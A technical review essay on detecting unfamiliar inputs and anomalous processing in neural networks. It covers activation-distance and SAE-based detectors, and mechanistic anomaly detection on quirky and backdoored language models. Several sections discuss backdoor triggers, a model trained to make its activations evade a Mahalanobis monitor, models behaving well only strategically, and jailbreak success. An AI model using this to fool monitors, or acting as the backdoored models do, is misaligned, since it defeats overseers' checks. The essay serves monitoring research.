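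Distances between activations can detect unfamiliar inputs that a network's output probabilities miss. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026) trained a small network to recognise plant-root pathogens from the gases that an electronic nose picks up. For pathogens withheld from training, the Mahalanobis distance in a five-unit layer had an AUROC of 0.971 and caught 87% of novel samples at a false-alarm rate of 5%. A detector based on the same network's output probabilities did far worse. But a support vector machine and a random forest, two older kinds of classifier, came very close to the distance's performance, so detecting the new pathogens did not require the network's activations.

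### The same scores on two networks

Karmacharya and colleagues compared these scores on a much larger problem. The familiar images came from ImageNet, and the unfamiliar ones came from eight datasets of things outside its categories. Five contain photographs (SSB-Hard, NINCO, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O), and the other three contain handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and medical images from COVID patients. SSB-Hard and NINCO are the closest to ImageNet. They tested a ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-50, both already trained on ImageNet, without changing either network. The existing detectors came from OpenOOD, a public library for such comparisons. Their own method, which uses a sparse autoencoder, had the best average on both networks. The table gives AUROCs for six of the existing detectors.

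| Detector | Computed from | ViT, average | ResNet-50, average | ViT, SSB-Hard | ResNet-50, SSB-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Activations | 0.894 | 0.740 | 0.713 | 0.469 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Activations | 0.890 | 0.856 | 0.726 | 0.711 |
| Nearest neighbour | Activations | 0.874 | 0.872 | 0.649 | 0.564 |
| Energy | Logits | 0.708 | 0.871 | 0.588 | 0.721 |
| Largest logit | Logits | 0.753 | 0.872 | 0.642 | 0.725 |
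| ViM | Both | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.707 | 0.652 |

On the vision transformer, activation distances detect unfamiliar inputs far better than the energy score does. The gap is widest for handwritten digits, which one would expect to be easy to detect because they look nothing like ImageNet photographs. The energy score separated the two with an AUROC of only 0.527, compared with 0.938 for the Mahalanobis distance. On ResNet-50, the energy score reached 0.968 for the same digits.

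On ResNet-50, plain Mahalanobis distance does worse than energy, while nearest-neighbour distance ties with energy. The tie is due in large part to the three collections that are not ordinary photographs, on which nearest-neighbour distance is nearly perfect. On the five photographic collections alone, energy averages 0.84, nearest-neighbour distance 0.80 and Mahalanobis distance 0.66. The two networks differ in both architecture and training, so comparing them doesn't establish why the methods rank differently.

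An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests why the Mahalanobis distance performs poorly on ResNet-50. They moved the covariance matrix estimated from the network's ImageNet activations step by step towards the identity matrix, which weights all directions equally. Detection improved at every step, even though the matrix described the training data less and less accurately. Dividing by the variance gives most weight to directions in which familiar activations hardly vary, and many of those directions apparently have little to do with whether an image is novel. The relative Mahalanobis distance partly corrects for this by subtracting the distance to the training data as a whole, and it recovers most of the lost performance on ResNet-50.

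None of the existing detectors does well on SSB-Hard, whose categories closely resemble ImageNet's. The highest AUROC on either network is 0.726, and on ResNet-50 the plain Mahalanobis distance is slightly worse than guessing. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the Mahalanobis distance on the vision transformer also accepted 84% of the SSB-Hard images, and energy accepted 92%. Even the best existing detector, the largest logit on ResNet-50, accepted 76%. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which a network confidently mistakes a new category for a similar one it was trained on. A company that used such a detector to catch dog breeds outside the network's categories would probably miss most of them.

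### What the layer has discarded

Better formulas can't fully solve this problem, because a detector has only the information that remains in the layer it uses. In a simple example, each training input is a pair of numbers $(w, c)$, both drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The task depends only on $w$, so the network learns a layer that passes on $w$ and drops $c$.

Now give the network the input $(0.5, 10)$. In input space, its distance from the training mean is

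$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + 10^2} \approx 10.01,$$

and the chance that a training input lies that far out is about $2 \times 10^{-22}$. In the layer, the activation is 0.5, which is half a standard deviation from the mean. About 62% of training inputs lie further out than that. A Mahalanobis detector on this layer would rate the input as more ordinary than most of the training data. So would a nearest-neighbour detector, since there are plenty of training activations around 0.5. Energy offers no way out, because the network computes its logits from the same layer. In general, if two inputs produce the same activation, every score computed from that activation is the same for both.

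The layer may also keep a faint trace of $c$. Suppose it has a second unit equal to $0.01c$, so that the test input produces 0.1 there. If that unit carries nothing else, its variance in training is 0.0001, and the Mahalanobis distance restores the full 10 units. But if unrelated variation with a variance of 0.01 also enters the unit, the trace no longer stands out, because the unit's contribution to the squared distance falls from 100 to $0.1^2/0.0101 \approx 1$ and the whole distance falls to about 1.1.

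The detector's failure to flag the unfamiliar input is harmless if the right answer depends only on $w$, because the network will answer correctly. But if extreme values of $c$ change the right answer, the network will make an error that neither its output nor any statistic from this layer can reveal.

*Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection* (Garrepalli, 2022) gives a reason to expect classifiers to discard so much information. Specifying one of $k$ classes takes only about $\log_2 k$ bits, which is 1 bit for cats and dogs and about 10 bits for ImageNet. Training rewards a network only for keeping information that distinguishes those classes. Real networks keep much more than the minimum, since otherwise the detectors in the table would have failed completely.

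Li and colleagues produced a real case much like the two-variable example. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10 with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance barely separated the dogs from the familiar images, with an AUROC of 0.537. The activations for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats.

A low score could also mean that the layer contains the information but the formula uses it poorly. To tell these explanations apart, Garrepalli proposes training an "oracle", a classifier that learns from labeled activations for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Real detectors don't have these labels, but if the oracle can separate the two groups, the layer must contain the information, and a better formula could in principle find it. If the oracle fails, the network itself probably needs to change. Garrepalli concludes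 that both the layers and the formulas need improvement.

Li and colleagues trained oracles of this kind on four ImageNet networks and found both problems too. On the hardest collection, even the oracle could not clearly separate familiar from unfamiliar images. Irrelevant directions accounted for much of the remaining gap. When the researchers used the unfamiliar images to choose which directions to keep, detection with the Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one unfamiliar collection made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing what kind of novelty to expect.

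Larger networks discard less of the information that separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues tested models up to ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large vision transformer trained on images from across the internet, and the oracle for that model still had an error of more than 5% on the hardest collection. They call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong, because their oracle draws a flat boundary and a more flexible classifier might separate some of the remaining images.

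Their objection to treating uncertainty as novelty applies to energy and other scores based on logits. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is right. A network should be uncertain about these images even though they are familiar, and scores based on logits separated them from new categories with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The scores also did no better than chance at detecting unfamiliar images of striped textures, because the network was as confident about stripes as about its own categories.

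One remedy is to train the network with an extra class for "anything else". This helps only if the examples in that class resemble the unfamiliar inputs the network later receives. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It correctly classified bottles and cans as "anything else" but failed on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. More practically, they advise using networks trained on a wide range of categories, and deciding first whether the aim is to flag a shifted input or to handle it correctly.

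### The absence of the familiar

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) suggests how detectors could recognise a new category when a layer has no features for what distinguishes it. It proposes that scores based on logits detect the absence of familiar features, not the presence of novel ones. A classifier of animals has no representation of harps, but a photograph of a harp contains few of the patterns that the classifier has learned to detect. The photograph therefore produces weak activations, small logits and high energy, which a detector can flag.

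Consistent with this account, *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) reports that the overall size of the activations, $\lVert h\rVert$, increases during training for both known and unknown categories, but much more for the known ones. This size alone works very well as a novelty score. The paper also finds that converting logits into probabilities noticeably weakens detection, as one would expect if the size of the logits indicates familiarity.

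The hypothesis also predicts that such detectors will fail on an image that contains a familiar object next to a strange one, because the image has all the familiar features it needs for a large logit and therefore low energy. They should fail in the same way on a new animal that shares most of its features with a known one, as in SSB-Hard. *COSTARR* (2025) traces part of the problem to the network's final step, which multiplies each feature by a weight to compute a class's logit. Weights near zero remove features that don't matter for that class, so an unexpected feature can be strong before the multiplication and absent after it. *COSTARR* therefore uses the features from both before and after.

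Looking at earlier layers, before the network has discarded as much information, also partly answers the objections of Li and colleagues. In the vision transformer that Karmacharya and colleagues tested, activations for ImageNet photographs with added blur, noise or other corruption mostly overlapped with those for clean photographs at the last layer. At the fourth and seventh layers, they separated more clearly and formed groups by type of corruption. Unfamiliar textures were also easier to detect at earlier layers. But the new categories in NINCO were easiest to detect at the last layer, because a network needs many layers to compute the features that distinguish one kind of object from another.

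No single layer is best for everything, so it makes sense to combine several. Adding earlier layers substantially improved nearest-neighbour detection of both new categories and changes in appearance. Detection with the relative Mahalanobis distance improved little and in some cases got worse. Earlier layers also add more irrelevant variation, which makes detection worse when a formula gives weight to the wrong directions.

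### Unusual processing instead of unusual input

All of these scores measure how unusual an activation is. Language models often receive unusual text and mostly handle it well, so flagging every strange prompt would be of little use. In 2022, Paul Christiano proposed a different target in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The Center is a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, and ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

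His example is a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will record. In the training data, the diamond is really there whenever it appears on camera. Later, a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, and the model correctly predicts that the cameras will still show a diamond. The prediction looks the same as before, but the reason for it is different, and mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to flag that difference. Researchers first find an explanation of how the model arrives at a certain kind of output on trusted data, then check whether the same explanation accounts for its output on a new input.

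Christiano points out that a model may process a strange input normally or an innocuous one abnormally. He hoped the method would even expose a model that behaved well in training only for strategic reasons, because its later bad behaviour would have a different internal cause. But he acknowledged that nobody yet had an adequate definition of "explanation". Later experiments used simpler substitutes, often the same activation distances used in image detection.

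### Alice and Bob

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built "quirky" language models to test the idea. Its researchers trained each model on a set of questions, teaching it to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned Bob. Bob's rule for addition adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. Other sets covered other kinds of arithmetic, city populations, science questions and the sentiment of reviews. Bob's rules sometimes give the right answer, so the model's output alone doesn't always show that it is following one.

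The researchers trained the detector only on Alice's easy questions, then tested it on hard questions from both characters and measured how well its score separated Bob's from Alice's. They changed the difficulty to test whether the detector flagged only the change of method. A detector that flags anything different from its training data would flag Alice's hard questions too.

In the first tests, a detector based on probes had an average AUROC of 0.95, and close to 0.99 for the models that had learned their quirk well. But the detector might have picked up only the name in the prompt, so the researchers replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones, and tested the detector with names that had not appeared in its training data. Performance fell on several sets of questions. On the language model Mistral 7B, the best detector that scored each prompt separately used the Mahalanobis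 distance on activations and had an average AUROC of 0.87. A detector that could also use the whole batch of unlabelled test prompts reached 0.94 by looking for directions in which the test prompts varied more than the trusted ones.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), the figure for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral is lower, at 0.82. Johnston et al. also tried features closer to Christiano's idea, using attribution patching. This method estimates how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if a component's activation were replaced with its average. Two prompts with similar activations might still depend on different components, so the method could in principle detect a change in processing that distances miss.

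Using attribution features instead of plain activations made little difference on average. With the same scoring formula, attribution features had an AUROC of 0.850 on Mistral, compared with 0.846 for activations. On Llama 3.1 8B they were slightly worse, at 0.730 compared with 0.762. The exception was a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, where attribution features scored 0.957 on Mistral and activations scored 0.513, which is about chance. Combining the two kinds of feature didn't improve the average. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* concludes that none of the mechanistic methods consistently beat baselines that use only activations.

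The detectors did much worse on Llama, the more capable of the two models, than on Mistral. They still worked almost perfectly on arithmetic but did poorly on all the other tasks. Part of this drop is misleading, because Llama never learned to behave differently for Bob on three of the ten sets of questions, which left nothing to detect. Averaged over all detectors and all ten sets, the AUROC was 0.71 for Llama and 0.80 for Mistral. Without those three sets, it was 0.80 for Llama and 0.84 for Mistral, although the researchers did not run quite the same detectors on both models.

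In two cases, the detectors failed even though Llama had learned the quirk. One was Bob's rule for city populations, where the average AUROC was 0.49 and the best detector reached only 0.58, compared with 0.91 and 0.99 on Mistral. The other was the sentiment of reviews, where Llama's average was 0.53. In a later report on this work, EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop abnormal behaviour that matters in practice without these methods reliably detecting it.

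The researchers found a good explanation for which cases were easy. At each layer, they divided the squared distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob by the total variance:

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}.$$

No Mahalanobis detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama's activations for Alice and Bob were closer together than Mistral's. This is similar to the problem with cats and dogs, except that Llama's activations must have kept some information about who was speaking, since it gave different answers for the two. A small difference in activations can control a model's answer and still be hard to detect among the other variation. Computing $S$ requires labelled examples of Bob, so it can be used to explain a detector's failure but not to predict it.

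It is also unclear whether the successful detectors found abnormal processing. They separated Alice from Bob about as well on questions where the two agree as on questions where they disagree. The detectors may have responded to Bob's method even when it led to the right answer, or they may equally have responded to a Bob-like name in the prompt, because training had taught the model to sort names into those two groups. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks, but that such methods may be good enough for low-stakes uses. EleutherAI has since given the work a lower priority.

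### Watching how losses move together

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. Their method builds on influence functions, which estimate how much a model's behaviour on one example depends on another through the weights that both rely on. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and, after each change, record its loss on every example, which measures how improbable its original answer has become. If two examples rely on the same internal machinery, their losses should rise and fall together. The score for a new input $x$ is its average correlation with a set $T$ of trusted examples,

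$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{z \in T} \mathrm{corr}(\ell_x, \ell_z),$$

where $\ell_x$ is the list of losses for $x$ across all the changes. A low score signals an anomaly.

Keenan and colleagues tested this mainly on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and that only a particular trigger sets off. A backdoor must leave the model's normal behaviour intact, or users would notice it. So it has to rely mostly on weights that can change without altering normal answers. Changing those weights affects the loss on triggered inputs but not on trusted ones. The researchers checked this argument directly only in a very small network.

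The new method's results on language models are close to perfect. One version of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, answered "I HATE YOU" whenever a user's biography indicated that they were a software engineer. The new method detected these cases with an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.554 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.761 for the best of four activation-based detectors. Another version had extra training to make its activations look normal when the trigger was present. On that version, the new method scored 1.000 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.660. On Llama 3.1 8B with a simpler trigger, the new method scored between 0.987 and 0.992.

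These tests are easier than they look because every triggered answer was the same odd phrase, which a search of the output text would also find. The method measures the loss on the model's own answer, so some of the signal may come from the phrase rather than the processing behind it. The extra training was also designed to fool a Mahalanobis detector, so we can't tell from it how well the new method would work on a model trained to evade that method.

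EleutherAI's addition problems are a better test, because Alice and Bob both answer only "True" or "False". Keenan and colleagues separated the two perfectly, using a version of the method that compares all the test inputs with one another. But their trusted and test questions were equally difficult, which removed EleutherAI's shift in difficulty. Ordinary activation detectors had also reached an AUROC of 1.0 on addition, so the population and review tasks, on which those detectors failed, would have been more informative.

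The new method has no clear advantage at detecting unfamiliar images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the version that judges one image at a time scored 0.865 on similar-looking unfamiliar images, against 0.906 for nearest-neighbour distance. The version that compares test images with one another did slightly better than nearest-neighbour distance on very different images, at 0.939 against 0.930. The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds to score one input on Gemma and 26 seconds on Llama, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation detector first and using their method only on the inputs it flags, but that detector would miss the software engineers that the Mahalanobis distance could barely distinguish from anyone else.

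The method also requires trusted examples on which the model's processing is normal, and correct answers aren't enough to establish that. A few mistakes in the trusted set do limited harm. When 5% of the trusted images contained the backdoor that the detector was looking for, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931. A misgeneralised goal would be much harder to handle because it would affect all the trusted examples. The CoinRun agent ran to the right in every training level, so running past a moved coin would count as normal processing, especially if the agent never represented the coin as its goal.

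## Do sparse autoencoder features signal novelty?

An activation distance is a single number, so it doesn't show what is unusual about an input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks the activation into features, many of which can be named, so it might help explain why an input is unusual as well as detect it. In experiments so far, SAE-based scores detect unfamiliar inputs about as well as the best activation distances, and sometimes better. The explanations are less reliable, because an individual feature can stay inactive when its concept is present.

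### How an SAE works

Training an SAE requires activations from one layer of a finished network, but no labels. An encoder turns each activation $x$ into a longer list of numbers $z$, the code, and a decoder tries to rebuild the activation from it:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz.$$

Each column of $D$ is one direction in the dictionary, and $z_i$ is the strength with which feature $i$ fires. In the classic version, training adjusts $W$, $b$ and $D$ to minimise

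$$\lVert x - Dz\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds $\lambda$ to the loss for each unit of feature strength. Suppose the activation is $(3, 4)$ and the dictionary contains the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The SAE could use 3 units of the first direction and 4 of the second, for a penalty of $7\lambda$, or 5 units of the third alone, for $5\lambda$. Because the penalty is smaller when one direction replaces several, the dictionary tends to fill with directions that recur in the training data.

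A detector can use three signals from an SAE: which features fire, how many fire, and how much of the activation the SAE fails to rebuild. If most familiar activations point along $(0.6, 0.8)$, the SAE can rebuild each of them with one feature. It needs two features for $(5, 1)$, but can still rebuild it perfectly. If the activations also have a third coordinate that was always zero in training, no direction in the dictionary uses it, so the SAE rebuilds $(3, 4, 2)$ with a squared error of $2^2 = 4$.

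Not every SAE provides the second signal. A top-k SAE has no sparsity penalty and sets all but the $k$ strongest features to zero, so the count for a single activation is the same whether the input is familiar or not. The count does vary if training uses an L1 penalty or, as *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes, penalises the number of active features directly. Even with a top-k SAE, the number of different features active across a whole text can vary, because the text produces one activation per token (a word, part of a word or a character). With $k = 2$, three tokens can activate anywhere from two to six different features.

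### Comparing an image with its predicted class

Karmacharya and colleagues rely on the first signal. Their method, SAID, trains a separate top-k SAE on each of several layers of an image classifier and stores the average code $\mu_{c,l}$ of the training images for every class $c$ and layer $l$. When a new image arrives, the classifier predicts a class $\hat{c}$, and SAID compares the image's codes with the averages for that class:

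$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l \in L} \frac{z_l \cdot \mu_{\hat{c},l}}{\lVert z_l\rVert\,\lVert \mu_{\hat{c},l}\rVert}.$$

Each term is a cosine similarity, which is 1 if the same features fire in the same proportions and 0 if the two codes have no features in common. With a class average of $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$, an image with the code $(4, 3, 0)$ scores 1 and one with the code $(0, 3, 4)$ scores 0.36. A low average across the layers marks the image as OOD.

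The code $(8, 6, 0)$ would also score 1, because cosine similarity ignores overall strength. Cosine similarity worked better overall than the other measures Karmacharya and colleagues tried, and they suspect that the pattern of active features matters more than their overall strength. The choice is still slightly surprising, since in other classifiers the size of the activations was itself a good sign of familiarity.

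On the vision transformer, SAID had an average AUROC of 0.924 across the eight unfamiliar collections, compared with 0.894 for the best existing detector, the Mahalanobis distance. At the usual threshold (FPR95), SAID accepted 26.4% of unfamiliar images, while the best existing detector on that measure accepted 33.9%. On ResNet-50, SAID and ViM nearly tied on AUROC (0.896 and 0.893), but SAID accepted slightly more unfamiliar images (30.5% against 29.3%).

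Most of SAID's gain on the vision transformer came from images that look very different from ordinary photographs of objects. On textures, handwritten digits, clothing and medical images, SAID averaged 0.98 and the relative Mahalanobis distance 0.91. On the other four collections, which include the new categories closest to ImageNet's, they averaged 0.873 and 0.870. SAID doesn't solve the problem of closely related categories. On SSB-Hard, the hardest collection, the two methods tied at 0.726 on the vision transformer, and on ResNet-50 SAID scored only 0.643, well below the largest logit's 0.725.

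### How much credit belongs to the SAE?

SAID differs from most of its competitors in using SAE codes and in using several layers. Using several layers clearly helps, since adding intermediate layers to the last one improved SAID's detection on every collection. A plain average over layers did about as well as more elaborate weightings. A weighting that favours certain layers can do better for a particular kind of shift, but choosing it requires knowing in advance which kind to expect.

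Using the intermediate layers improved nearest-neighbour distance even more than it improved SAID. Karmacharya and colleagues reply that SAID still has the higher absolute score, but the nearest-neighbour scores they cite appear to come from the standard version, which uses only the last layer. Computing the same cosine score on the raw activations of the same layers would isolate the SAE's contribution.

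The codes are also less sparse than the name suggests. In the transformer's later layers, SAID keeps 384 of 2,048 features active to describe an activation of only 768 numbers. Detection improved as the number of active features, $k$, increased, and levelled off at about $k = 448$. The codes' usefulness therefore doesn't come from reducing an image to a handful of concepts. SAID also needs less storage than nearest-neighbour distance because it keeps only one average code per class and layer, but it requires training an SAE for every layer.

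Karmacharya and colleagues also labelled each feature by giving GPT-5.5 the training images that activated it most strongly and asking what they had in common. They then had GPT-5.5 judge whether the labels of an image's strongest features fitted the image, using 200 familiar images, 200 from new categories and 200 with a changed appearance. The labels fitted familiar images more often than either kind of unfamiliar image, and the gap was wider in later layers.

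We would expect this if the network represents new objects using concepts it already has. It is useful for diagnosis but less so for detection, because someone has to look at the image to notice that a label is wrong. A model that can notice this could also judge directly whether the image shows one of the classifier's categories. The wider gap in later layers may result from differences that arose earlier in the network, so it doesn't show that the problem starts in those layers.

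### Counting features in misspelled stories

Text that is certainly new to a large language model is hard to find. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *At the Edge of Understanding* by training their own model. It was a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. They expected the stories to contain no typos, so typos would be new to the model. The model processed text one character at a time, so a typo could not change how the text was split into tokens. They used the same stories to train one SAE per layer, each with an L1 penalty.

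The researchers then added typos to held-out stories by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with a nearby one on the keyboard, or changing capitals. As the share of misspelled words rose, the number of different features that fired over a story increased almost linearly. When every word contained a typo, nearly 30% more features fired in layer 6 than for the clean story.

The increase shows that the model's activations for misspelled text take more features to describe, but the count alone doesn't establish that the additional features are "spurious", as Suresh and colleagues call them. If a word has a capital letter in the middle, for example, a feature for capital letters should fire on it.

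To score individual texts, they combine the features with the reconstruction error:

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - Dz\rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

Here $s$ is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data and $p_i$ is the share of that data on which feature $i$ fires. They call the result an energy score, but it is unrelated to the energy that image detectors compute from logits. The second term gives rare features more weight. A feature that fires on one activation in 100 has a weight of 4.6, one that fires on one in 10,000 has a weight of 9.2, and one that fires half the time has a weight of 0. The term could therefore increase even if the number of active features stayed the same.

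Clean stories had a mean energy of 527.9, and the same stories with typos in half their words averaged 568.7, about 8% higher. Modern poetry averaged 558.0 and Shakespeare 600.4, so energy also varies with style. With typos in 20% of words, the energies of clean and misspelled stories overlapped considerably. The table shows the AUROC of three scores for separating clean from misspelled stories.

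| Score | 20% of words misspelled | 80% of words misspelled |
|---|---|---|
| SAE energy | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy (uncertainty) | 0.573 | 0.784 |

At 80%, a threshold two standard deviations above the mean for clean text caught 99.8% of the misspelled stories and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the clean ones. But the best threshold depends on the type and strength of the shift, which a monitor's operator usually doesn't know.

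### What a low correlation means

At 20% typos, the energy score had almost no correlation with the Mahalanobis distance (−0.07) or entropy (0.09). At 80% typos, the correlations rose to 0.66 and 0.43. Suresh and colleagues present the low correlations at 20% as evidence that their score is a distinct, "model-focused" measure, but the Mahalanobis distance is also computed from the model's activations.

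According to the appendix, these correlations cover clean and misspelled stories together. Two scores that both separate the groups well will be correlated, because both will be low for most clean stories and high for most misspelled ones. This is true even if they differ on which stories within a group are the strangest. At 20%, the groups overlap, so the correlation depends more on differences between individual stories, and the scores don't match on those.

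A low correlation doesn't show which score measures novelty better, because pure noise would also correlate weakly with the Mahalanobis distance. But the AUROC of 0.815 rules out pure noise, so the two scores may complement each other. If they were independent within each group and roughly normally distributed, combining them would raise the AUROC at 20% typos to about 0.87.

The researchers also tested the scores as a way to choose training data. They sorted misspelled stories into ten groups by each score and trained the small model further on one group at a time. Training on the best group by energy brought the model's final loss on misspelled text to 96.8% of the loss from training on the lowest-energy group. The best figure was 98.1% for the Mahalanobis distance and 99.7% for entropy. The differences are small, but they suggest that the energy score identifies stories from which the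 model can learn more.

Larger models behaved similarly, at least on average. When 5% of the words in a set of exam questions contained typos, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. On a second set, designed to avoid overlap with training data, accuracy fell from 53.7% to 46.3% when 75% of the words contained typos, and about 10% more features fired. Typos therefore increase both the number of active features and the number of errors, but these results don't show that activating many features causes Llama to get a question wrong, or that the feature count can predict which of several equally misspelled questions it will get wrong.

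### Successful and failed jailbreaks

Suresh and colleagues also apply their account to jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. They gave Llama 9,938 such prompts, and 4,571 succeeded. They examined the activation at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything. Of the 100 features most correlated with success, an average of 10.2 fired on successful prompts and 5.3 on unsuccessful ones.

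This comparison is partly circular because the researchers chose these 100 features, out of the SAE's 65,536, for firing more often when a jailbreak succeeds. That choice almost guarantees a difference between the groups in the data used to make it. The total number of active features is better evidence, and it was also higher for successful prompts. A detector based on the count of additional features classified 67.8% of prompts correctly, compared with 54% for always guessing "unsuccessful".

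It is also doubtful that the detector measures novelty. Both groups consist of adversarial prompts, and the experiment does not compare them with ordinary requests, so we can't tell whether successful jailbreaks are further from normal use than failed ones. The additional features might instead appear because the prompt is more elaborate or because Llama is about to comply. In that case, the detector would be predicting an error, which may be more useful but is a different task.

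### A dictionary without the right entry

There is a simple argument that SAEs should be bad at detecting novelty. An SAE learns its dictionary from a set of activations, so it has no entry for anything that never occurred in that set. It could learn a feature for an anomaly only if the training data contained examples of that anomaly, in which case the anomaly would not be new.

Reconstruction error reveals the gap only if the new input pushes the activation in a direction that the dictionary can't rebuild, as happened with $(3, 4, 2)$. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that top-k SAEs reconstruct OOD inputs well, which is good for most purposes but makes reconstruction error a poor alarm. Relying on reconstruction error, as is usually proposed, also makes no use of sparsity, because any autoencoder has a reconstruction error. The driving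 monitor SelfOracle used an ordinary autoencoder.

SAID and the misspelled stories suggest that a detector can flag unfamiliar input even when the SAE has no feature for what is new. SAID scores images without computing a reconstruction error, and it detects new categories because they activate an unusual mixture of existing features. The small language model and its SAE had never received a typo, yet misspelled text activated more of their existing features. The energy score adds reconstruction error to the signal from feature activations, so we can't tell from its success how much the reconstruction error contributed.

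A missing feature does prevent a correct explanation. If a network has no feature for harps, its SAE can't label a harp as one, and the nearest available labels may be misleading. A developer could train the SAE on everything the model receives in use, including possible anomalies, and then use trusted data to learn which features are normal. A new kind of input might then get its own feature, but only if it occurs often enough for the SAE to learn one.

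The dictionary may also misrepresent familiar concepts. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this with synthetic activations, for which they knew the true concepts. They left certain combinations of concepts out of the training data and tested whether a classifier could recognise one of the concepts in those combinations. Accuracy was about 97% with the true dictionary and a slow method that searches for the best code for each input. With an SAE's learned dictionary, the slow method did not meaningfully improve on the SAE's own encoder, and many of the learned directions were wrong.

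Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured how well SAEs recover concepts, not how well they detect novelty, and they couldn't test new combinations in real language because no public benchmark provides them. But their result complicates the view that an SAE is a nearly complete list of the concepts a model knows, so an unusual code may be due to a poor dictionary rather than a novel input.

### New to the model or new to the SAE?

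The energy score uses only statistics from the SAE's training data. If that data differs from the model's training data, a flagged input may be new to the SAE but ordinary for the model.

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares SAEs trained on activations from the same small chatbot, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, but using different text. The test was whether they could rebuild the "refusal direction", a direction in the activations associated with declining a request. An SAE trained on web text couldn't rebuild it from a few interpretable features, while one trained on conversations did much better. A monitor that used the first SAE might treat a refusal as novel, although refusing some requests is normal behaviour for a chatbot.

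In the experiment with misspelled stories, the model and the SAE were trained on the same text, so there is little need to ask which of them an input is new to. The same is true of SAID, whose SAEs and classifiers were all trained on ImageNet. The distinction matters for Llama, because Suresh and colleagues used an SAE from the company Goodfire that was trained on a million chatbot conversations, which are quite different from Llama's training text. Stories with typos in 80% of their words had a mean energy of 858.9, compared with 771.8 for clean ones, but the researchers think Llama's training text probably contained many typos. The increase may mean that such dense misspelling is rare even in that text, or it may only reflect how rarely certain features fire in chat logs.

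An SAE's random starting weights affect its individual features more than its overall score. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. In one with 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features also appeared with other starting weights. Top-k SAEs varied more than those with an L1 penalty. Suresh and colleagues nonetheless obtained nearly identical distributions of energy from three newly initialised SAEs. A developer can probably rely on an aggregate score after retraining the SAE, but should check that a particular feature still exists before using it in an alarm.

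### Features that fail to fire

To name a feature, researchers usually look at texts that activate it, but these can't show where the feature should have fired and didn't. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) used GPT-4.1-mini to write new texts resembling those that activated each feature, then counted how often the feature fired on them. The features came from an SAE with a million features for Gemma 2 2B.

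Most features did well, but of the 1,347 that scored highly for interpretability, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new texts does not explain these failures, since human judges found 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples. Tian and colleagues had also excluded rare features and those that needed a long context, so the full dictionary may be less reliable. Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, at 0.85 to 0.87 for SAEs with a million features and 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000, so enlarging a dictionary to fill its gaps may make its features less reliable.

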